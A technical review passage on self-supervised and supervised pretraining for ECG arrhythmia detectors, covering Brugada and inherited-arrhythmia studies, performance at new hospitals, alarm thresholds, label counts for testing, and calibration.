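The failure to transfer between hospitals is a clear warning against using a Brugada detector at a hospital where it wasn't trained. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because when every model is near chance, the comparison cannot show whether one encoder holds more relevant information than another. HUCA's labels can be learned within that hospital. In *Brugada Detection from 12-Lead ECG Using a Multi-Scale Hybrid Transformer with Explainability*, An, Li and colleagues trained and tested a network on separate parts of HUCA and reached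 an AUROC of 0.867. Differences between the cohorts are therefore a likely cause of the failure.

*Brugada-HUCA* (Costa Cortez and Garcia Iglesias, 2026) describes 12-second recordings sampled 100 times per second. Experts labelled them by whether a Brugada-type pattern was present, and seven of the 76 cases are "other/atypical". The 2023 study in Lugano used 1,000 samples per second and recorded patients when their ECGs did not show the type 1 pattern. Its controls were people with suspected Brugada syndrome and a negative ajmaline test. If BrSwiss includes similar patients, a model trained on it has to detect subtle signs of the syndrome, while HUCA mostly tests for a visible pattern.

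The benefit of pretraining can carry over to another dataset when the target is easier to define. Monachino and colleagues, whose team shares members with Zanchi's, trained atrial fibrillation detectors on 1% of the CinC 2017 dataset and tested them on the Georgia dataset. The fine-tuned pretrained encoder scored 0.881, while two networks trained from scratch scored 0.502 and 0.540.

The conclusion also depends on which models are tested, because pretraining helped large transformers a lot but compact networks hardly at all. The large networks' failures may partly reflect their training settings, since earlier benchmarks found that a poor learning rate can make a good pretrained transformer perform no better than chance.

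### The VICReg study

Ronan and colleagues reached a much more favourable result with self-supervised pretraining. They set aside every patient with a Brugada label and pretrained a convolutional network on 90% of the others. Saleh and colleagues put the pretraining set at almost four million ECGs. The method, VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation), makes two altered copies of each ECG and minimises:

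loss = λS + μV + νC

S is the average squared difference between the copies' embeddings. V penalizes any number in the embedding that varies too little across ECGs, and C penalizes numbers that carry overlapping information. The constants λ, μ and ν weight the three terms. V prevents collapse because it is largest when every ECG has the same embedding, so VICReg does not need other patients' ECGs as negatives.

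The program made the copies by moving the starting point of the ECG, cutting the signal into equal pieces and shuffling them, rescaling the voltage and adding noise. Shuffling disrupts the order of the beats but leaves most ST segments intact, so it does less harm when detecting Brugada syndrome than when detecting an irregular rhythm. Rescaling is riskier because the diagnosis depends on an absolute height of 0.2 millivolts.

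The researchers then fine-tuned the network on 142 Brugada ECGs and 258 others, according to Saleh and colleagues. The others were hard negatives from patients whose records mentioned Brugada but whose ECGs the electrophysiologist had rejected. On the test patients, the AUROC was 0.88 with pretraining and 0.76 without it, the AUPRC was 0.82 compared with 0.67, and sensitivity was 0.61 compared with 0.33. The published specificities, 0.80 with pretraining and 0.70 without it, are identical to the negative predictive values and do not fit the balanced accuracies, which imply specificities of about 0.89 and 0.91. Pretraining therefore seems to have nearly doubled the share of cases found at a similar rate of false alarms.

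The test set was a quarter of the patients, about 31 with the pattern and 54 without. By a standard approximation, the AUROCs have standard errors of about 0.04 and 0.06, so the gain of 0.12 is large but imprecise. Ronan and colleagues did not publish a confidence interval for the gain.

The baseline was also at a disadvantage. The researchers chose the network's design for its performance on the VICReg task, then trained the same design from scratch on the small labelled set. It had 36 blocks of four convolutional layers each, and its training was so unstable that they kept only versions with an AUROC of at least 0.85 on both the training and validation data. Zanchi and colleagues found that pretraining helps when a network trains poorly from random weights, as this one did.

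Zanchi, Conte and Faraci tested VICReg on the Swiss patients with a different convolutional network, based on EfficientNet and pretrained on 1.7 million four-second segments. After fine-tuning, its AUROC was 0.930, compared with 0.935 for the same type of network without pretraining and 0.940 with InfoNCE pretraining. These differences are within the variation between runs, so VICReg's large gain in New York did not recur with a baseline that trained well.

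Ronan and colleagues applied the New York model to the remaining 10% of patients, none of whom had a Brugada label, and three electrophysiologists confirmed 34 new cases. A mediocre detector can therefore help a hospital find more positive cases for the next round of training, if experts have time to check the cases it flags.

### Pretraining on a condition that looks similar

Pretraining on a task closer to the diagnosis may teach a model things that a more general task does not. Saleh and colleagues tested this with ECGs from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. Their labelled set had 176 ECGs with Brugada syndrome, 176 with right bundle branch block and 352 normal ones. Right bundle branch block is a conduction fault that can mimic Brugada syndrome. They deliberately trained on only a quarter of the labelled set, including 44 Brugada cases.

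Without pretraining, the network reached an AUROC of 0.962. Supervised pretraining on 19,472 other ECGs from the hospital, in which the network learned to distinguish bundle branch block from normal, raised the AUROC to 0.981 and sensitivity from 0.762 to 0.857. Six versions with self-supervised pretraining had AUROCs between 0.940 and 0.970. When the network was trained on 80% of the labelled set instead, it was close to perfect without pretraining, and pretraining added little.

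These results suggest that features learned from a similar-looking condition can help. But bundle branch block was also one of the negative classes in the final task, so the supervised pretraining supplied thousands of extra labelled negatives. The significance tests resampled individual heartbeats rather than patients, which makes small gains look more certain than they are.

Saleh and colleagues also ran their models on 611 ECGs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center that resembled Brugada syndrome but were not true cases. The network without pretraining wrongly flagged 26% of them, self-supervised versions flagged 1% to 56%, and versions with supervised pretraining flagged 20% or 59%, depending on the dataset. Because the collection has no true cases, a network that called every ECG negative would get a perfect score, so the low rates do not show that a model can recognise Brugada syndrome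 at Vanderbilt.

### Long QT syndrome and ARVC

*Towards Automated Diagnosis of Inherited Arrhythmias* covers a larger group, with 1,344 ECGs from 645 patients at 13 Canadian centres: 121 with ARVC, 268 with long QT syndrome and 256 controls. The task was to tell the three groups apart. The researchers split the data by patient, with 70% of patients for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing, which leaves about 18 ARVC patients in the test set.

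After fine-tuning, the four pretrained models scored between 0.889 and 0.910. The researchers also built LASAN, a small network that processes each lead separately and then relates them to one another. It scored 0.911 when trained from scratch. So far, the results agree with those of Zanchi and colleagues, because a suitable small network made pretraining unnecessary.

Combining LASAN with pretrained features improved the results. The four hybrids scored from 0.932 to 0.990, and the best used HuBERT-ECG. LASAN could already learn the task alone, so the improvement did not come from fixing failed training. This is the best evidence here that pretrained encoders hold useful information about inherited arrhythmias. However, the hybrids are also larger networks, and the study did not rule out size as an explanation by including a hybrid with a random encoder as a baseline.

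The score of 0.990 needs checking for other reasons. HuBERT-ECG was the weakest of the four models with both a linear probe and ordinary fine-tuning. The training and test sets included patients from the same hospitals, so a network could exploit equipment differences if some hospitals supplied more of one disease. Blanking leads V1 to V3 harmed LASAN's detection of ARVC most, which fits the disease, but the researchers ran that check only on LASAN, not on the hybrid. The published tables may also contain a copying error, since all five figures for another model, Deep-ECG-SSL, are identical under two training methods.

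### What would reconcile the findings

The table sets each network trained from scratch beside the pretrained versions from the same study.

| Study | Condition and cases | AUROC from scratch | AUROC with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanchi and colleagues | Brugada, 87 | 0.932 | 0.962 |
| Zanchi, Conte and Faraci | Brugada, 87 | 0.935 | 0.930 (VICReg), 0.940 (InfoNCE) |
| Saleh and colleagues | Brugada, 44 in training | 0.962 | 0.940–0.970 (self-supervised), 0.971–0.981 (supervised) |
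| Ronan and colleagues | Brugada, 123 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| *Towards Automated Diagnosis of Inherited Arrhythmias* | ARVC, 121; long QT, 268 | 0.911 | 0.889–0.910 (fine-tuned), 0.932–0.990 (hybrid) |

The largest gain is over the weakest baseline, so differences in baseline strength could explain most of the disagreement. But the New York study also had harder negatives, which may have left more room for improvement. Training the compact ECG-CPC network from scratch on the New York patients would separate these explanations. If it also reached 0.88, VICReg's advantage would be that it makes a difficult network trainable.

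A direct test of whether pretraining supplies useful features or only makes training easier would compare three starting points for the same network: random weights, pretrained weights, and pretrained weights shuffled within each layer. Shuffling destroys the features but preserves the sizes of the weights, which can help training. If the shuffled network performed as well as the pretrained one, the benefit would come from easier training. Comparing linear probes of a pretrained and a random encoder would be a second check, because a linear classifier is easy to train from any starting point.

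Either test needs more patients. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.030 in AUROC would require about 240 Brugada cases and 570 controls, nearly three times as many patients as BrSwiss has. BrSwiss, HUCA and the New York group have 286 cases between them, so a joint study could be large enough if the hospitals first agreed on who counts as a case or a control.

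## Performance at hospitals that supplied no training data

A detector can work well at the hospital that supplied its training data and fail elsewhere, as the Brugada models did when researchers moved them between Switzerland and Spain. Detectors for common arrhythmias seem to lose less performance at new hospitals. The loss depends on how much the new hospital's ECGs differ from the training data and on whether that hospital supplies labels for retraining.

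### What changes between hospitals

Some hospitals see far more arrhythmia than others. Atrial fibrillation appears in 1.8% of the ECGs in CODE (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026, *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*) and in about 7% of those in PTB-XL. Prevalence affects precision but does not by itself affect the AUROC.

The mix of patients can also change the AUROC. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* describes a network designed to detect signs of intermittent atrial fibrillation in ECGs with a normal rhythm. Its AUROC was 0.80 in a cohort of varied ages and 0.62 in cohorts of people of similar age. Atrial fibrillation is more common in older people, so a model can score well in a mixed-age group partly by detecting age.

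Recording equipment also differs. Public 12-lead datasets range from 257 to 1,000 samples per second. A QRS complex lasting 100 milliseconds fills 50 samples at 500 per second and 100 samples at 1,000 per second, so unless someone resamples the signal, a network trained at the lower rate would process a complex recorded at the higher rate as if it were twice as wide. Mains electricity adds interference at 50 hertz in Europe and 60 hertz in North America, and machines filter it out to different degrees. *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care* points out that patients' movements and the work of the staff add more noise in intensive care. *A Dataset and Benchmarks for Atrial Fibrillation Detection from Electrocardiograms* (Nassar, Maghsoodi and colleagues, 2025) provides labelled ECGs from intensive care patients for testing in that setting.

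The same label can mean different things in different datasets. In CODE, the label for atrial fibrillation describes the ECG. In the part of MIMIC-IV that Li, Bonassi and colleagues used, 12% of the records have a diagnosis code for atrial fibrillation, but that code describes the patient's illness, so the ECG itself may show a normal rhythm.

### Three tests that papers call generalisation

The easiest test is a random split, in which researchers train a model on some of a hospital's patients and test it on the rest. The ECG machines and labelling habits stay the same, so the score applies only to new patients at that hospital.

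In a harder test, researchers take an encoder trained on one dataset and use its embeddings to train a new classifier on labelled ECGs from a second hospital. This shows whether the embeddings are useful there. But the second hospital has to supply labels, and the new classifier can adjust to how common each arrhythmia is at that hospital and how ECGs are labelled there.

The hardest test, zero-shot transfer, applies a finished model, including its classifier, to a new hospital's ECGs without any changes. It is the only one of these tests that estimates how well the model would perform at a hospital without labels.

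*ECG-SSL* (2026) allows a rough comparison of the last two. It introduces OpenECG, a benchmark of 1,233,337 ECGs from 483,837 patients. According to the abstract, the data come from nine centres in four countries, but the paper's table lists eight datasets from five countries, which together contain all the ECGs. MIMIC-IV and CODE-15 supply 93% of the ECGs, all unlabelled. The other six datasets have labels for 24 conditions, including arrhythmias.

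The researchers pretrained networks with three methods: SimCLR, which is contrastive; BYOL, which uses one altered copy of an ECG to predict the embedding of another; and MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of the signal. They left one labelled dataset at a time out of pretraining and described this as simulating a hospital with no local training data. However, the scores they report for this experiment are identical to those they report elsewhere for networks pretrained with the target dataset included. For the four datasets in their label-efficiency table, the scores are also identical to those from fine-tuning on all of the target dataset's labels.

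A separate table gives scores for models pretrained without the target dataset. The next table averages these scores across the three methods and adds the result without pretraining. The paper calls the CSN dataset Chapman.

| Target dataset | No pretraining | Pretraining without the target | Pretraining with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC | 0.895 | 0.897 | 0.927 |
| PTB-XL | 0.882 | 0.900 | 0.912 |
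| CSN | 0.920 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
| Georgia | 0.645 | 0.686 | 0.701 |

If all these networks were fine-tuned on the same target labels, pretraining raised the AUROC by 0.036 on average when it included the target's unlabelled ECGs and by 0.020 when it did not. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from including the target's recordings. This supports continuing pretraining on local ECGs, although the pretraining data may have included the test recordings.

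The researchers also fine-tuned networks on one labelled dataset and applied them unchanged to another. The average AUROC was 0.740 for SimCLR, 0.749 for BYOL and 0.750 for MAE. Networks fine-tuned on the target dataset averaged between 0.818 and 0.825, so AUROC was about 0.07 to 0.09 lower without local labels. Transfer worked best between the two Chinese collections, CPSC and CSN, with an average of 0.89. Networks fine-tuned on Georgia averaged only 0.68 on the other datasets.

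Two of the paper's other conclusions need caution. It states that self-supervised models transfer better than supervised ones, but its tables include no network with supervised pretraining. It also states that BYOL reached 94% of its full performance with 10% of the labels, but the figure calculated from the AUROCs in its table is 74% on each of the four datasets.

### DeepECG at eleven other sources

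The largest test of unchanged models comes from the Montreal Heart Institute. In *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026) built two models that recognise 77 ECG findings. DeepECG-SL is a supervised network with 1.5 million parameters, which they chose after 670 training runs. They pretrained DeepECG-SSL, which has 90 million parameters, on 1.9 million unlabelled ECGs from Montreal, CODE-15 and MIMIC-IV, using masking and the segment pairs of CLOCS.

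Both models were then trained on the same 1,017,720 labelled ECGs from Montreal, so the main comparison shows what self-supervised pretraining adds when labels are plentiful.

The researchers tested the models on four public datasets (UK Biobank, the Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging, PTB-XL and part of MIMIC-IV) and at seven health centres, two of them also in Montreal. To create a common set of labels for comparing sites, two cardiologists assigned the 77 findings to 10,075 distinct report statements, and a third settled disagreements. A language model trained on these statements then labelled the reports from the health centres and the Canadian study.

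| Test data | ECGs | DeepECG-SSL | DeepECG-SL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Heart Institute | 287,039 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Four public datasets | 373,865 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| Seven health centres | 507,538 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

The self-supervised model, DeepECG-SSL, lost 0.009 on the public datasets and 0.007 at the health centres, while the supervised model lost 0.012 and 0.009. The differences between the models are too small to matter in practice. The comparison on the public datasets also slightly favours DeepECG-SSL, because about 65% of those test ECGs come from MIMIC-IV, and its pretraining included unlabelled ECGs from other patients in that database.

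The researchers micro-averaged the AUROCs in the table, pooling the scores for all 77 findings before calculating one AUROC. This gives much higher values than macro-averaging. Suppose 80 of 100 ECGs show sinus rhythm and one shows third-degree heart block. A program could ignore the signal and give every ECG a score of 0.8 for sinus rhythm and 0.01 for block. Its AUROC for each finding, and therefore its macro-AUROC, would be 0.5, but its micro-AUROC would be 0.91. DeepECG's 0.98 is therefore not comparable with the macro-AUROCs from other benchmarks.

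AUROCs stayed above 0.92 for rhythm disorders, 0.95 for atrial fibrillation and 0.96 for conduction faults. Detection of heart attack and poor blood supply transferred much less well. For these, DeepECG-SL scored 0.984 in Montreal, 0.954 at the health centres and 0.867 on the public datasets, and DeepECG-SSL scored almost the same.

Self-supervision helped more when the researchers reduced the training data. DeepECG-SSL led by 0.09 with 1% of the data, but the models were level with 10% or more. Even 1% of the Montreal training set is about 10,000 labelled ECGs. A smaller task, telling two genetic types of long QT syndrome apart, used 334 labelled ECGs. DeepECG-SSL scored 0.931 and DeepECG-SL 0.850 on 127 test ECGs. These all came from Montreal, so the result does not show how either model would perform at another hospital.

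A high score at the hospital that supplied the training data does not guarantee a high score at other hospitals. The researchers fine-tuned both DeepECG models, ECGFounder and ECG-FM to predict atrial fibrillation within five years from ECGs in normal rhythm. All four scored between 0.73 and 0.74 in Montreal. On MIMIC-IV, DeepECG-SSL scored 0.715 and the other three scored 0.711, 0.62 and 0.573. This task concerns future arrhythmia, but a detector's score at its training hospital could also mislead other hospitals deciding whether to use it.

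### What signal cleaning changed

Differences in the recordings had a far larger effect than the choice between supervised and self-supervised training. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues wrote a program that prepares ECGs from other sites in three steps:

1. It removes frequencies below 1 hertz if they are much stronger than the 1 to 30 hertz range, which contains most of the diagnostic signal.
2. It flattens narrow peaks in the frequency spectrum, such as interference from mains electricity.
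3. It rescales the voltages to the range of the Montreal recordings.

The most striking result is a rise in AUROC from 0.741 to 0.992. The model was probably DeepECG-SL, although the article's main text does not name it. *Foundation models for generalizable electrocardiogram interpretation* (2025), an earlier version of the article, reports that the researchers developed the program because DeepECG-SL had transferred poorly at first. The final score of 0.992 also matches DeepECG-SL's result in Montreal, where DeepECG-SSL scored 0.990.

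Both figures are for the Montreal Heart Institute, so the rise did not happen at a new hospital, although the article's discussion presents it as an effect of noise at new sites. The cause is also unclear, because the Montreal recordings served as the reference and the program only converted their voltages to millivolts. A network trained on millivolts can fail badly if its input is in other units, so a mismatch in scale could have caused the rise.

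Two other datasets give better evidence about transfer. Cleaning the signals raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.995 on the Canadian ageing study and from 0.813 to 0.988 on UK Biobank. UK Biobank had strong low-frequency noise from patient movement and a peak at 50 hertz. Cleaning hardly changed the results on PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV, whose signals already resembled the training data.

The cleaning steps don't require diagnostic labels, so a hospital with few labels should compare the units, voltage range and frequency content of its ECGs with those of the model's training data before paying for more labels.

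### Whether self-supervised models lose less

The clearest evidence for self-supervision comes from single heartbeats. Ayyub and colleagues trained the same transformer once on unlabelled beats, using their TransECG-SSL method, and once on labelled beats. They then tested each encoder on another database with a linear probe trained on that database's labels. The databases included INCART, which contains half-hour recordings from St Petersburg, and SVDB, whose recordings contain many premature beats that start above the ventricles.

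The table gives balanced accuracy after each move. The change in brackets is relative to an encoder trained with the same method on the target database.

| Move | Self-supervised | Supervised | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH to INCART | 0.367 (−0.016) | 0.332 (−0.038) | 0.281 |
| INCART to MIT-BIH | 0.551 (−0.031) | 0.428 (−0.132) | 0.482 |
| MIT-BIH to SVDB | 0.556 (−0.091) | 0.486 (−0.080) | 0.388 |
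| INCART to SVDB | 0.589 (−0.057) | 0.429 (−0.138) | 0.388 |

The self-supervised encoder scored higher than the supervised one in all four transfers between datasets, and its score dropped less in three of them. When transferred from INCART to MIT-BIH, the supervised encoder did worse than an untrained one. Its training set had 119,850 beats from only 21 patients, so it may have learned features specific to those patients.

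Neither encoder solved the problem of rare beats. After the move from MIT-BIH to INCART, the self-supervised version found 88% of premature ventricular beats but only 7% of premature beats from above the ventricles. A version pretrained on INCART itself found only 10% of these, so the move was not the main cause. The way the data was prepared may be partly responsible. Each input covers half a second on either side of one beat, which usually excludes the previous beat. The network then cannot measure how early a beat arrived, which is often the main sign that a normally shaped beat is premature.

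Li, Bonassi and colleagues reached a different result for rhythm labels. They trained more than 120 networks, with 20,000 to 200 million parameters, on up to 90% of CODE, some using its six labels and others using no labels. For familiar data, they measured the loss on the remaining 10% of CODE. For unfamiliar data, they trained a linear classifier on each new dataset, so they did not test finished models without further training.

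The next table gives the loss on unfamiliar data for their largest networks. Lower is better, and only values within a row are comparable.

| Test labels | ResNet, supervised | ResNet, self-supervised | Transformer, supervised | Transformer, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, rhythm | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| CPSC2018 | 0.131 | 0.172 | 0.234 | 0.207 |
| CSN | 0.068 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.100 |
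| EchoNext, structural disease | 0.228 | 0.213 | 0.221 | 0.215 |
| MIMIC-IV, patient's sex | 0.577 | 0.516 | 0.561 | 0.501 |

The supervised ResNet was best on all three datasets with arrhythmia labels. This is unsurprising, because CODE's labels include atrial fibrillation, first-degree heart block, and fast and slow sinus rhythm, which the new datasets also cover. Self-supervision was better for detecting structural disease and predicting sex, about which CODE's labels give no direct information.

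With transformers, self-supervision was better in every row. Ayyub and colleagues also used a transformer, so the type of network may explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies.

Which pretraining method works better also depends on the amount of pretraining data. With 100 to 1,000 ECGs from CODE, the self-supervised ResNet had a lower loss on PTB-XL's rhythm labels than the supervised version (0.087 compared with 0.109). The supervised version overtook it at around 10,000 ECGs, and with more than a million its loss was 0.051, compared with 0.073 for the self-supervised version. Supervised pretraining therefore suits a hospital that can obtain an encoder trained on a very large labelled collection, while self-supervision is safer if only a small collection is available.

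The study's most prominent claim for self-supervision concerns how improvement carries over from familiar to unfamiliar data. The researchers fitted this formula:

excess loss on new data = K × (excess loss on CODE)^κ

Excess loss is the part that a larger network or more data could still remove, and K is a constant. A larger κ means that reducing the excess loss on CODE reduces it more on the new task. For predicting sex, κ was 0.383 for self-supervised ResNets and 0.050 for supervised ones, so halving the excess loss on CODE would remove 23% and 3% of the excess loss on the new task, respectively. For PTB-XL's rhythm labels, the reductions would be 21% and 11%.

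These percentages are hard to compare because the supervised loss on CODE measures errors in diagnosis, while the self-supervised loss measures errors in the pretraining task. The exponent also describes the rate of improvement, so a model that improves more slowly can still have the lower loss, as the supervised ResNet did on rhythm.

A comparison limited to atrial fibrillation also favours supervised pretraining. *FOUND-AF* tested nine pretrained models from five families on four datasets: CinC 2017, CPSC2021 and two collections of long recordings, AFDB and LTAFDB. ECGFounder, which was pretrained on recorded diagnoses, performed best overall, ahead of self-supervised models such as HuBERT-ECG, ST-MEM and ECG-JEPA. It also balanced accuracy, speed and memory use well. However, the models differ in network architecture and training data, so supervision may not be the only reason for its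 lead.

Self-supervised models appear to lose less performance at new hospitals than supervised models when the original labels are few or do not cover the new task. For common rhythms with a large labelled source dataset, supervised models transfer at least as well. DeepECG comes closest to a direct comparison of the two using unchanged models, but Li, Bonassi and colleagues point out that its self-supervised network is 60 times larger than its supervised one. Repeating the test with two networks of the same design, and reporting each rhythm separately, would give a much firmer answer.

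### Results by age, sex and ethnicity

A model can keep its average score at a new hospital and still miss more arrhythmias in some patients than in others. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues compared results for men and women, and for three age groups (under 55, 55 to 75, and over 75). For both DeepECG models, sensitivity differed by less than 0.1 between groups and the false-positive rate by less than 0.02. An earlier version of the paper gave a limit of 0.010 for both measures, which for sensitivity is a tenth of the later limit.

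A difference just below 0.1 would be large for a dangerous rhythm, since it could mean finding 90 of 100 cases in men but only about 80 in women. Pooling the results could also hide a much larger gap for a single arrhythmia. Suppose a set of ECGs from women contains 1,500 positive findings, including 20 cases of atrial fibrillation. If the model missed ten of those 20 cases, its sensitivity for atrial fibrillation would be 0.50, but its pooled sensitivity would fall by only 10/1,500, or about 0.007. A hospital needs the results for each rhythm in each group, along with the number of cases.

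There is little evidence on younger patients, as several of DeepECG's large external cohorts consist mainly of adults aged 45 to 85, and the researchers caution that performance in children remains unknown. They give no results by ethnicity and call for tests across racial and socioeconomic groups, because their test sites were mostly in North America. OpenECG does not provide this analysis either, because its datasets record demographic information inconsistently. Comparing its datasets by country would not be a substitute, since a difference between a Chinese and a German dataset could come from the patients, the machines or the labels.

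## Thresholds, false alarms and the labels needed to check a model

A detector gives each ECG a score. To help clinicians decide whether to act, a hospital sets a threshold, called the operating point, and the detector raises an alarm for every score at or above it. The threshold determines both sensitivity, the share of people with the arrhythmia who trigger an alarm, and specificity, the share of people without it who do not trigger one.

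### From a score to an alarm

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people for atrial fibrillation, which 1% of them have, using a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The detector raises an alarm for 90 of the 100 people who have the condition and for 495 (5%) of the 9,900 who don't. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. This share is called the positive predictive value, or precision.

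In a clinic where 10% of 10,000 patients have fibrillation, the same detector would raise 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so 67% of its alarms would be correct. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

AUROC summarises a detector's ranking over all thresholds, but a hospital uses only one, so a high AUROC does not determine the number of false alarms. The detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.98 if the scores of people with and without fibrillation follow two bell curves of equal width. The table shows how it would perform at four thresholds when 100 of 10,000 people have fibrillation. The last column gives the share of alarms that would be correct at 10% prevalence.

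| Specificity | Sensitivity | True alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms, 1% prevalence | Correct alarms, 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 98 | 1,980 | 5% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 67% |
| 99% | 73% | 73 | 99 | 42% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 43% | 43 | 10 | 81% | 98% |

The right threshold depends on the harm done by a missed case and by a false alarm. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) describes this choice for public defibrillators, which must determine whether a rhythm needs a shock. The American Heart Association sets separate requirements for sensitivity and specificity, and specificity is usually harder to meet. The researchers chose the threshold with the highest specificity among those that met the sensitivity requirement. That threshold was 0.70, rather than the usual default of 0.5. They chose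 it using validation data and kept it fixed for the test, as it would be in a device in use.

Benchmarks of pretrained models give little information about performance at specific operating points. Al-Masud and colleagues rank models by macro-AUROC and put an exploratory analysis of threshold-based measures in an appendix. Berger and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity, specificity and predictive values whenever researchers have a particular clinical use in mind.

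### Using the same threshold at another hospital

If every score at a new hospital is higher by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the number of alarms rises. In the screening example, a rise of half a standard deviation would increase the false alarms from 495 to about 1,250.

Scores can also shift the other way, so that a model misses more positive ECGs. In *CardioLoom*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested a report-supervised model from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai on a type of heart failure, not an arrhythmia. They chose a threshold at Zhongshan and applied it unchanged at two other hospitals. Sensitivity fell from 68% to 50% at one and 44% at the other, while specificity stayed above 98%. Shifts can be more extreme between types of device. With thresholds set on 12-lead ECGs, Coppola and colleagues found that four of seven published models flagged almost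 every handheld recording as atrial fibrillation.

A threshold can also keep its specificity in new patients and still give mostly false alarms. *Artificial intelligence for prediction of atrial fibrillation in the stroke unit* used the first hour of ECG monitoring to predict which stroke patients had fibrillation that had not yet appeared. The researchers set the threshold to give 90% specificity in their own data and tested it on 1,519 patients from another study, 36 of whom had fibrillation. Specificity was still about 90%, but the model flagged 164 patients, only about 14 of them correctly, for a positive predictive value of 8%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients without fibrillation, was 98%, compared with 97.6% if the model had flagged nobody.

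For very rare conditions, even 99% specificity may be too low. Yu and colleagues set a threshold to target 99% specificity for cardiac amyloidosis, which was present in about 0.1% of their test ECGs. The model found 57 of 115 positive ECGs and raised 1,220 false alarms, so 4.5% of its alarms were correct.

### How many labelled ECGs a test needs

A hospital can check a detector's sensitivity only on people who have the arrhythmia. If the detector finds 18 of 20 cases, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could be quite different. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, gives the range of plausible values:

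[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of cases tested, p is the share detected, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table applies the formula to several results. Its last two columns show how many unselected ECGs an expert would have to read, on average, to find that many cases at a prevalence of 1% and at the rate of third-degree heart block in PTB-XL (16 in 21,837).

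| Cases detected | 95% interval for sensitivity | ECGs to read at 1% prevalence | ECGs to read for third-degree block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% | 300 | 4,100 |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | 2,000 | 27,000 |
| 30 of 33 | 76% to 97% | 3,300 | 45,000 |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% | 20,000 | 273,000 |

The formula does not depend on how the detector was trained, so pretraining does not reduce the number of labels needed for testing. Estimates by Al-Masud and colleagues for structural heart disease suggest that ECG-JEPA needs about 270 training labels to match a network trained from scratch on 1,000. That saves 730 labels, which is few compared with the 20,000 ECGs an expert might have to read for a precise test. As pretraining improves, testing will account for a larger share of the labelling work.

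Testing a model in subgroups requires many more cases. Dividing 200 cases equally between men and women in three age groups leaves about 33 in each of the six groups, and the table shows how wide the interval is for that number. Getting 200 cases in every group would take 1,200 cases, or about 120,000 unselected ECGs at 1% prevalence. If sensitivity is 90% in men and 80% in women, a study needs about 200 cases of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

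Collecting several ECGs from each patient can't make up for having few patients. The 115 ECGs with amyloidosis in the study by Yu and colleagues came from only 11 people. Treating the ECGs as independent would give an interval of 41% to 59% for sensitivity, but Yu and colleagues resampled patients and got 22% to 75%. Their test set of 108,173 ECGs included only four from the three patients with ARVC, an inherited disease of the right ventricle.

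Having experts read only the ECGs that the detector flags needs few labels and measures the positive predictive value, but it cannot find missed cases. In the screening example, ten people with fibrillation are among the 9,415 whom the detector did not flag. If an expert read a random 500 of those ECGs, there would be a 58% chance of finding none of the ten. Reading more of the ECGs that scored just below the threshold would find more missed cases, but the analysis would then have to correct for the uneven sampling.

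Estimating specificity requires screening far fewer people than estimating sensitivity, because most people do not have the arrhythmia. If 950 of 1,000 people without fibrillation trigger no alarm, the 95% confidence interval for specificity is 93.5% to 96.2%. At 1% prevalence, even this narrow range corresponds to between 380 and 650 false alarms per 10,000 people screened.

### Whether a predicted probability means what it says

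Some uses require a probability as well as an alarm, for instance to decide which patients should wear a monitor for two weeks. A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the ECGs to which it gives a 20% probability of fibrillation really show it. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). For a single diagnosis, researchers sort the predictions into M bins and calculate:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) |oₘ − pₘ|

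N is the total number of ECGs, nₘ is the number in bin m, pₘ is the mean predicted probability in that bin, and oₘ is the share of ECGs in the bin that show the condition. When a model chooses among several diagnoses, researchers usually compare its confidence in its top choice with how often that choice is correct.

Suppose a model gives 900 ECGs a mean predicted probability of fibrillation of 5%, and 2% of them show it. It gives another 100 ECGs a mean prediction of 80%, and 50% of them show it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.057. The 100 high-risk ECGs contribute more than half of this error, but the ECE of 5.7 percentage points is much smaller than the 30-point overestimate of their risk.

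*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse-wave signals, warns that a model can get a low ECE by always making the same prediction. In the screening example, giving everyone a 1% probability would produce an ECE of zero without identifying any cases. The ECE also depends on the number of bins, because using more bins reveals finer errors but leaves fewer ECGs in each, which increases the effect of chance.

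Training on few labels seems to make overconfidence more likely. *SafeECGMatch* (2026) compared training on both labelled and unlabelled ECGs with ordinary supervised training. In two tests, the supervised networks had accuracies of 0.73 and 0.69 and expected calibration errors of 0.24 and 0.25. If all the calibration error came from overconfidence, their average confidence was about 0.97 and 0.94.

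### Correcting the probabilities

Platt scaling corrects a model's probabilities with just two numbers, a and b:

new probability = σ(a × ln[p/(1 − p)] + b)

Here p is the original probability and σ is the function the linear probe uses to turn a sum into a probability. The number a stretches or compresses the predictions, and b shifts them all up or down. If a is positive, the order of the ECGs stays the same, so the AUROC does not change.

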